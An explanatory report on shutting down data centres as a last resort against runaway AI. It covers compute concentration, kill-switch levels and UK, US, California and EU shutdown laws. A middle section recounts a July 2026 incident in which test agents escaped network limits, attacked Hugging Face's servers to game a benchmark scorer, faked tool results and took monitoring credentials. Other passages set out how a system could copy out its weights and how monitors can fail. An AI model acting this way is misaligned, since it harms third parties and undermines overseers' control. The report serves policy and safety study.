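# Shutting down or destroying data centres as a last resort against runaway AI

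## What it means to stop an AI system by stopping its computers

Advanced AI systems run on specialised chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand in buildings called data centres. Some people argue that if such a system ever escaped human control, its makers or a government could stop it by switching off the data centres or, at the extreme, destroying them. They propose holding this measure in reserve in case every earlier safeguard fails. Stopping a large AI system this way can be harder than switching off an ordinary computer, mainly because the system may be running in many places at once.

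Researchers call the failure "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, uses the term for situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This definition excludes software that acts only when a person tells it to, as well as single-purpose software such as a faulty autopilot or trading program, however much damage it does. The system responsible is called a runaway (or rogue) AI. It need not be malicious or conscious. An agent pursuing an ordinary task by unauthorised means would qualify if nobody managed to restrain it and the harm could grow large enough.

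People who accept the RAND definition could still disagree about whether a particular incident meets it, so an official can't use the definition alone to decide when to act. Somani and colleagues point to warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, but they find no agreement on which signs matter most and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

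### What a model needs in order to run

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Running it takes chips to do the arithmetic, electricity for the chips, and usually a network connection to receive requests and send out the model's answers and commands. The model cannot run without chips and power. If only the network is cut, it can still compute but cannot act on anything outside the building. The weights are harder to deal with, because anyone with access to the file can copy it. Cutting the power to a building does not erase its disks or affect a copy in another country.

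Developers use chips both to train models and to serve them. During training, the chips process an enormous amount of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's weights, which are numbers, until its outputs improve. Training the largest models uses a great many chips for weeks or months. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. It takes far less compute (processing capacity, which in practice means chips) than training, and the amount needed for a given level of ability has been falling.

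Suppose a developer trains a model in building A and later serves it from A, B and C. If someone cuts the power to A halfway through training, the run stops. Because no finished weights exist anywhere, that may be enough to stop the system until the developer restarts from a saved copy of the unfinished model. Cutting the power to A a month after launch stops only the copies there, while those in B and C keep running. If a disk in building D also holds the finished weights, the developer, a thief or conceivably the system itself could start more copies there.

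### How concentrated the chips are

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the New Carlisle site in Indiana first, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing hardware. Amazon owns the site, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it. Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, was second at about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI, a research organisation, bases its figures on satellite images, permits and company statements. It estimates that about four in five of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The trend is clearer, as Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months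 since August 2024.

Even so, a single site holds a small share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that world AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026 was equivalent to about 20.2 million Nvidia H100 chips, which are widely used for AI. New Carlisle had the equivalent of about 0.69 million, or a little over 3%. The five largest sites on the list together had roughly a tenth. The whole list covers only about 26% of world capacity, although Epoch AI looked for the biggest sites first and doubts that it has missed many larger ones.

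Ownership is much more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at around a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together own just over 5%. Five American companies could therefore, in principle, switch off most of the world's AI chips, while closing any single building would switch off a few per cent at most.

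An order to shut down all of one owner's computers would also cut off many users with no connection to the runaway system. Epoch AI notes that Google's chips serve its own AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers who rent them. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving its models, and Epoch AI thinks the leading developers combined probably used less than half.

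A single developer's computing can also be spread across several sites. Epoch AI's site list shows Anthropic using six sites in late May 2026, two of them shared with other companies. New Carlisle accounted for about a third of the six sites' combined capacity, which doesn't include whatever Anthropic rents in Google's own data centres. Epoch AI doesn't report which models run where, but no model is physically tied to any one of these buildings. OpenAI's sites will also soon span more than one jurisdiction. The list includes a Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, which the Emirati company G42 owns and where the first large block of chips is due in December 2026.

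### Where the switch can sit

A kill switch can stop particular processes without shutting down a whole building. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines it as a means for an organisation to rapidly shut down processes that it believes are contributing to a harmful event. The paper compares this to the automatic systems in refineries and chemical plants that halt a process when conditions turn hazardous. The comparison makes AI look somewhat better prepared than it is. A refinery's engineers know which process they are protecting and have agreed beforehand what counts as hazardous, but RAND's researchers found no such agreement for loss of control.

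CSET's scheme sorts kill switches by the level at which they act, from physical hardware up to software and communications. At each level, someone has technical control, often someone other than the model's developer, and can act narrowly or broadly. The scheme applies to a model in a commercial data centre roughly as follows. The network examples and the contrast between one chip and an entire data centre are CSET's own.

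| Level | Who can act | Narrow action | Broad action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Developer, or the cloud company that serves the model | Close one customer's access | Withdraw the model from everyone |
| Network | Internet provider or cloud company | Block a single address | Cut the connections between many addresses |
| Chip | Operator of the machines | Disconnect one chip | Disable a whole class of chips |
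| Building | Owner of the data centre | Shut down one hall | Shut down the entire site |
| Power supply | Electricity company or grid operator | Cut the supply to one site | Cut the supply to an area |

Which of these measures would help depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address or closing an account could be enough. If an agent has left its contained environment without its operator noticing, responders may need several broad measures at once, which the companies involved would have to coordinate. Before anyone gives an order, responders have to find the source of the incident, work out the least disruptive remedy and reach the person who controls it. Afterwards, they have to check that it worked. Cutting the power should be the last resort, because it also shuts down everything else in the building.

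Cutting a data centre's power and destroying the building both stop its chips, but a power cut is easier to reverse. If officials turn out to be wrong, they can restore the electricity, and the harm is an outage. That makes it easier to act on weak evidence. But an owner who is losing money, or an operator whom the system has deceived, can also turn the site back on, even if officials were right to cut the power.

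Destruction removes that risk, but it can't be undone if the alarm was false. Its effect is also limited. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so an owner with money and a supply of new chips could probably rebuild about as quickly. Copies of the weights in other buildings would survive. The main argument for destruction is that a government can cut the power only where it has legal control or the owner's cooperation, and a foreign state may refuse both.

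### Turing's remark and the standard reply

The idea of cutting the power to intelligent machines is almost as old as the discussion of such machines. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a lecture the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing asked where we would stand if machines came to think more intelligently than we do. He said that even if we could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species. This brief remark comes from a passage on why people dislike the idea of thinking machines (full text in *The Essential Turing*, 2004). Turing wasn't proposing a safety measure, and his "even if" leaves open whether turning off the power would work.

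Earlier in the lecture, Turing described a property of digital computers that he called universality. With enough storage and speed, one such computer can do the work of any rival calculating machine if somebody supplies the right program. He drew no conclusion about power switches from this, but it is the basic reason why cutting the power is less effective than it seems, since a program doesn't depend on the particular machine it started on.

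Officials at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office put Turing's thought as a question to a visiting speaker, who wrote up the answer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The post, *Can't we just unplug it?*, coins the word "un-unpluggability" and lists six properties that make a system hard to shut down:

- Rapidity: the system gains power faster than people can react, as with a flash flood.
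- Imperceptibility: people don't notice the gain in power, or they notice it and miss the harmful purpose, as in a coup by trusted officers.
- Robustness: the system has no single point of failure, so whoever wants to stop it must find and disable many parts.
- Dependence: people rely on the system, as they do on large banks, and those who would lose by a shutdown resist it.
- Defence: the system can hit back or threaten to, whether with weapons and cyberattacks or with propaganda and legal protection.
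- Expansionism: the system copies itself or grows, like a computer virus or an invasive species, and in doing so tends to acquire the other five.

Any one of the six properties, if strong enough, could prevent people from stopping a system by cutting its power. The post sets aside the more familiar argument about motives, which holds that a system pursuing almost any task does better if nobody switches it off. The six properties are mechanical, and several can arise without any misbehaviour by an AI. Robustness is the clearest example. Because customers want the service to stay up, engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious flaw and already plan for someone cutting the power to some of their machines. As they get better at this, a single power switch does less to stop the system.

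The post is sceptical of late remedies. It calls faster shutdown mechanisms for data centres perhaps "a minor palliative", and predicts that licensing and monitoring of compute will do little once a system has escaped and is copying itself. Its main advice is to avoid building systems that people can't unplug. It predicts that the first obstacle to unplugging them will be dependence, including emotional attachment to AI companions. This raises the question, which the post mostly leaves open, of who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it" is.

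*Can we just pull the plug?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that companies depend on the revenue from models running in corporate data centres, so they are slow to turn the models off. It adds that a system smarter than its operators would hide its plans until it had a copy running elsewhere, perhaps in a hostile state's data centre or, in slimmed-down form, on stolen computers.

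Neither reply shows how likely any of this is, because both rely on analogy and on reasoning about what a very capable system would do. According to the forum post itself, the AI systems of its day could not yet build such redundancy for themselves. The number of places where a model could run undetected also depends on how many chips it needs, ranging from few if it needs tens of thousands of the best chips to a great many if it needs only a handful.

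### Time, credibility and reach

These objections come down to three tests for any proposed shutdown. The first is about time. People have to detect the problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision before the system can spread or do lasting harm. A switch that works in five minutes is no help if people take a week to recognise the incident. A rapid incident leaves less time to act, and an imperceptible one uses up that time before anyone notices. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

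A threat is credible when the people or state it targets believe that the other side can and will carry it out if they cross a stated line. Inside one country, credibility depends on whether a company or an official would really give up the revenue or accept the blame for a false alarm. Credibility is harder to establish between countries, because a government that threatens another state's data centre must convince that state that it is serious, and must also expect other states to tolerate the act without going to war. A threat is less believable if the side making it depends on the data centre, or if the data centre is defended.

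Reach is the share of the running copies, or of the compute able to run them, that a shutdown would stop. The reach needed depends on the aim. To halt the training of a very large model, a government may need to close only the site or sites where the training is happening. To get rid of a model that is already running and able to copy itself, it needs nearly total reach, because a single surviving copy can start the spread again. If Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had switched off every AI chip they owned at the end of 2025, 29% of world capacity would have remained, equivalent to nearly six million H100s.

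## How long it took to recognise and stop the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. (An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, using software tools.) OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 exercises in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got round both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

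The agents were trying to get a good score. Many had exercises with no valid solution, and they sought data from Hugging Face that could help them fool the automated scorer. Hugging Face found that they had reached five datasets of benchmark solutions but hadn't tampered with the models it offers the public. The incident therefore probably doesn't meet RAND's definition of loss of control, which requires potentially catastrophic results. It is still unusually good evidence about response times, because the companies and outside investigators have published much of the timeline to the minute.

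### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had signs of trouble before July. According to its technical report on the incident, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

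The agents then sent so much traffic to an internal server that it failed late on 4 July. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a clean replacement running by 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July the agents had built a new message board on the replacement. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' communication was.

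On 27 June, OpenAI had detected the problem and knew which test was causing it, but had not decided to stop. It began shutting the tests down 22 days after that alert.

### From the break-in to the last shutdown

The table counts from 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, when one of Hugging Face's servers first returned internal data to the agents.

| Date (UTC) | Event | Time since the break-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
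| 12 July, about 01:30 | Most agents on the message board stop running, for unknown reasons | 21 hours |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access | 2 days 10 hours |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source | 5 days |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping its ExploitGym runs | 8 days 13 hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were the likely source and tells Hugging Face | 9 days |
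| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work using the main model's family | 12 days |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model | 18 days |

Most of the attack had ended before anyone is known to have intervened. Many agents stopped early on 12 July, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues list as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they think an outside process probably killed the agents, because so many stopped at once and none had discussed running out of budget. They did not check the ends of the records to confirm this. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents about a day and a half later. Some noticed that their stolen credentials no longer worked, and a few decided to wait.

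Accounts of how quickly Hugging Face noticed the attack seem to conflict. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on the first day. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a technology firm's summary of Hugging Face's report, describes signals from several monitoring systems that nobody connected while the attack was under way. The weekend may have made this worse. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

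Safety filters on commercial AI models also slowed the investigation at first. Hugging Face wanted to use the models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the filters rejected the attack code it submitted. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself, and says it then did in hours what would usually take days.

Even so, Hugging Face could not tell whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.) The companies discovered the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had collected and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.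 For about a day, the two companies had been investigating the same incident without knowing it.

### What OpenAI stopped, and where

The alert that finally led OpenAI to act came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned a separate run, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also gained administrator control of a group of servers. Some of the agents were running on a different model from the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and they had regained access to one system using material left behind by earlier agents, most of which had stopped a week earlier.

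OpenAI then had to find everything that was running the main model. It locked down the weights of the model's family by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and serving of the main model and its derivatives. Four days later it shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been in light use. The earlier sweep had missed this version, even though OpenAI was searching its own machines for its own models and nobody was trying to hide them.

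This account of the containment comes only from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues' investigation covered events only up to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's response. As noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* points out, no independent party has investigated what happened on 19 July.

The incident also didn't test a shutdown from outside. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that OpenAI ran the evaluation on its own infrastructure, so OpenAI could stop the agents by ending its own jobs. Hugging Face could lock the agents out but couldn't switch them off, and no government tried to, although legislators introduced bills on the subject afterwards. The incident didn't show how agents would behave if they were trying to survive a shutdown, either. Wijk and colleagues found agents tampering with records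 of their own actions, but in every case they saw, the stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer.

### The time condition

The timing test for a shutdown can be written as an inequality:

*time to detect + attribute + decide + execute + verify < time the system needs to establish itself elsewhere*

Both sides start when the system first acts outside its limits. "Establish itself elsewhere" means becoming able to keep running after people shut down its original machines. The left side includes verification because a shutdown that misses something has to be repeated, and the system keeps the time it gained. For example, the agents had a new message board about two days after OpenAI's clean-up of 5 and 6 July.

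Adding up the five steps assumes that they happen one after another, but some can overlap, and whether attribution is needed depends on the remedy. Hugging Face cut off its attackers a week before it knew who they were, because it only had to close its own systems. Someone who wants to switch off the machines running an agent must first identify them. If those machines belonged to another company or were in another country, senior officials might also have to agree on what to do, and the delays in July did not include that step.

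Detection alone can take much longer than it did in the Hugging Face attack. One of OpenAI's systems accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August, at least six weeks later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access and 10 to 40 days after the discovery. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI passed on its finding the same day. Hugging Face had already noticed the attack and announced it publicly, so catching it did not depend on OpenAI's monitoring alone.

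### An illustration: copying the weights

None of the agents is known to have copied a model's weights, but a made-up example shows how short the right-hand side of the inequality could be. Suppose a system sends out a weights file of 1.05 terabytes, about the size of a model with 1.05 trillion weights stored at one byte each. The file is 8.4 trillion bits, so a connection carrying 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second would transfer it in 14 minutes.

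Such a connection could have sent the file nearly 250 times in the two days and ten hours that Hugging Face took to end the intrusion, and more than 20 times between OpenAI's alert on 19 July and the first move to stop the tests. If the transfer were the only obstacle, both responses would have been far too slow.

Of the other obstacles, limited outbound bandwidth is the easiest to quantify. At 100 megabits a second, the same transfer takes about 23 hours. At 40 megabits a second, it takes roughly as long as Hugging Face's whole response. Limiting how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights therefore gives a developer more time to respond, and an alarm on unusually large transfers could help it use that time. The largest single file that OpenAI's report describes its agents downloading was 731 megabytes, about 1/1,400 of the size in the example.

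A running agent also can't necessarily read its own weights, because it sends requests to a model that may be running on different machines. That seems to have been the case on 19 July. noze relays a clarification from an OpenAI researcher, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that the affected machines were not the chip clusters with access to the weights. This is second-hand and comes from the company whose security is in question. If it's right, the agents had at least one more barrier to cross before the 14 minutes could begin.

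The copy then needs somewhere to run. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the file alone would fill 14 of them, and the model needs more memory while working. The system would have to rent or take over suitable machines, connect them and set up the software without the owner noticing. The July agents took control of other people's computers, but OpenAI's report describes them using those computers to run commands and relay data, which takes far less hardware than running a large model.

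These obstacles could turn a matter of minutes into days or weeks, though the length of the delay is a guess. It would be shorter if the system had found its chips in advance or had a person helping it. Once a copy has left, recovering it is a different problem from stopping the original. The most useful time to intervene is therefore during the preparation, which in July lasted about three days, from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July to the break-in on 11 July.

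### OpenAI's plan for automatic shutdown

OpenAI's technical report, published in late August, describes a faster procedure. Automated monitors check the models' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. When the report came out, the company was still building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page quickly, and tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

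On 27 June staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, a severe alert stops the test unless staff can show that it is harmless. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, even an hour's delay would have left ample time to stop them. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it after studying this incident, and a known pattern is easier to recognise than a new one.

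An hour is still more than four times as long as the 14-minute transfer. The procedure works against something that fast only if the alarm goes off during the preparation or a machine can stop the run without a person.

Acting that fast increases the risk of false alarms. In a hypothetical case where monitors checked 10,000 agent runs a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand as severe, staff would get ten false pages a day. They might spend five hours ruling them out, and would probably start to take the pages less seriously. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate in its report and concedes that the line between cheating and a clever shortcut is difficult to draw during training. The planned automatic termination covers only evaluations, where false alarms may be tolerable because a mistaken stop wastes some computing time and staff can run the test again. If the same false-alarm rate applied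 to a model that millions of people were using, it would cut off paying customers several times a day, and the company would have a strong reason to raise the threshold or put a person back in charge of the decision.

The monitors also might not see the right evidence. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All of these were small tests, and the steps used to set them up remained visible, so a monitor reading the whole record could still have caught them. An automatic shutdown also has to run somewhere that agents can't reach, and on 19 July the agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool.

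## Laws that would let a government order a shutdown

In July 2026, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop its agents. Neither Britain nor the United States had a law designed to let an official order it to stop them, although legislators in both countries were working on one. By early June, a British MP had proposed a power to shut down data centres. The draft of the main American bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. California's governor followed with a plan in the autumn. European Union officials already have a related power to get a model withdrawn from the European market.

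### Britain's "last-resort powers"

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the British power in amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for computer systems that essential services rely on. The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs sponsored the amendment, including two Conservatives, a member of Plaid Cymru and an independent.

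*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, published by the UK Parliament, would allow regulations that give the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems that they make available. Parliament would have to pass the clause, and ministers would then have to write the regulations, before anyone could order a shutdown.

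The minister could use the powers only in an "AI security or operational emergency". For this, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a computer system covered by the bill has been compromised, that the use of an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it has a reasonable likelihood of leading to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The AI need not have acted on its own, so a criminal gang's use of a model to attack the power grid could qualify.

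The minister can therefore act before the catastrophe, but only after the compromise has occurred. A developer's discovery that its model was hiding dangerous abilities would not be enough on its own.

The definitions also seem to exclude models that nobody has released. An AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to organisations running essential services. OpenAI's July agents were running in an internal test, so they would probably have fallen outside the definition even if the test had taken place in Britain. The amendment's provisions on equipment and drills do cover training sites, but a minister would apparently have no grounds to order a shutdown until the developer made the system available. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, suggests otherwise in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down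 rogue AI systems*, arguing that the amendment would help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil.

The preparatory duties are the most practical part of NC12. Operators of data centres used to train or run AI would have to:

- install whatever equipment they need to obey a shutdown direction
- maintain a secure channel on which the minister can reach them
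- hold regular exercises to check that they can receive and carry out a direction
- report on the incident, and take steps to prevent another, before restarting.

Breaking these rules would be an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator had broken them or might be about to, the regulations could let officials close the premises or turn off the systems. Officials would then have to give the operator written notice, with reasons, and explain its right to go to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel what officials had required, and could order compensation.

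The text requires notice only of "the action taken", as soon as reasonably practicable, although Computer Weekly describes the notice as a warning given as far ahead as possible. The notice and the High Court route apply to this enforcement action, not to the original shutdown direction. An operator could presumably still seek ordinary judicial review of the direction. The direction is also subject to a political check, as the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House.

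### The Lords version and the government's position

The government had not endorsed NC12 when Computer Weekly reported on it, and the Commons had not yet considered it on 3 June 2026. By mid-July the bill was in the House of Lords, where Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power, which suggests that the Commons had not added Sobel's. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Clement-Jones's amendment would let ministers shut down dangerous AI systems, and data centres too if national security were under threat. He called it a "vital safety net". TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* adds that he saw it strictly as a last resort, and that Sobel was planning a separate bill to stop the development of superintelligent AI in Britain.

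Ministers meanwhile sought different powers. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* contains a government clause on "vendor-related directions", which would let a minister forbid, on national security grounds, an organisation that provides essential services from using a supplier's product, wherever the supplier is based. The government could make a British water company stop using a foreign AI service, but the service would keep running for everyone else. The minister would normally have to consult both the organisation and the supplier first, unless consultation would harm national security.

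On 19 October the government tabled a further amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a comment piece on UnHerd, Smith (2026) objects that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Inspection could help the government recognise a problem sooner, but it doesn't determine who can order a shutdown. In late October, neither Sobel's nor Clement-Jones's version of the shutdown power was law.

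### The US AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would place the duty to prepare on the companies that run AI systems, not on building owners. The sponsors' draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers any company that runs a very large AI system, offers it to others as a service and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as very large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices.

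The revenue condition leaves out a well-funded laboratory that has built a powerful model but sells little or nothing. The Secretary of Homeland Security could change the definitions, and would have to update them within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after.

Also within 90 days, the Secretary would have to require covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop serving a model, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The department would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down, so the requirement could take effect three months before the guidance is published. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated approach, in which a company might first slow the model, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an older version.

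An emergency order would depend on a "covered incident". There are four kinds, all of which must occur outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
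- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Examples of the last kind include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. This category is much broader than RAND's definition of loss of control, which requires potentially catastrophic consequences. Officials could act before anyone was hurt, which is difficult under NC12. But models pursue unintended goals fairly often in small ways, and a coding assistant that deleted a customer's tests to make a program appear to work might qualify on a literal reading.

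The exception for testing creates the opposite problem. In July, OpenAI was running agents through a benchmark, a structured test, when they attacked servers outside it. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the whole episode took place during testing. The government could answer that a test stops being a test once it reaches somebody else's computers. The draft doesn't settle the point, even though a test that gets out of control is the case Congress now has most reason to worry about.

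The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and find that a covered incident had occurred. The department could then order any proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had obeyed, which the department would then check. There is no deadline in hours for the shutdown itself.

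The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. Whether $20 million is enough depends on how much the company earns. If its model brought in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times its daily income. If the model brought in $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the company could pay the fine with 15% of that income and keep the model running. The department also couldn't impose a fine without first giving notice and a chance for a hearing. For a large company that refused to comply,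 the more serious threat is probably the Attorney General's power to take it to court.

In late August, PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the bill, by then H.R. 9917, as still in committee.

### Other proposals in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to equip it with a kill switch. The company, not the government, would control the switch. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and that Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay.

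The Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other members of the House introduced in July, comes closer to covering models that are still in development. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN thought the House was unlikely to pass anything substantive soon, because members were about to leave for the midterm elections.

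### California, from veto to proposal

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful AI models to maintain the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in his veto message that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous.

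Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, when he signed an executive order giving state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The order did not impose a kill switch, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a story by Turkey's Anadolu Agency, describes a report that recommended a state power to order shutdowns. Officials would need strong evidence that a catastrophe was imminent or that people were in serious danger of losing control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that dealt with the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

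The state would use this power only if a company refused to contain its system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers of large systems would also have to show beforehand that they could shut their models down. They would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report most serious incidents, and Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) adds that they would have 24 hours to report imminent catastrophic risks.

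A shorter reporting deadline is less useful than it seems, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack, which had ended a week earlier. If the reporting period had started on 20 July, the federal bill's 15-day limit would have expired on 4 August and California's 48-hour limit on 22 July. A deadline that started with the security alert of 27 June would have made more difference, but the staff who handled that alert didn't think it was serious.

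Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted it passed before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). If that fails, governor-elect Xavier Becerra may take it up. He has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

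### The European Union's recall power

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first discuss the matter with the provider, and the article sets no emergency timetable.

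The Commission's power resembles a product-safety regulator's power to take a faulty appliance off the market. That suits a model European customers are using, but withdrawing it from the European market doesn't necessarily stop it from running in Texas. The table compares the Commission's power with the three proposals that would let officials order a shutdown in an emergency. It omits Kennedy's bill, which would leave the decision to companies.

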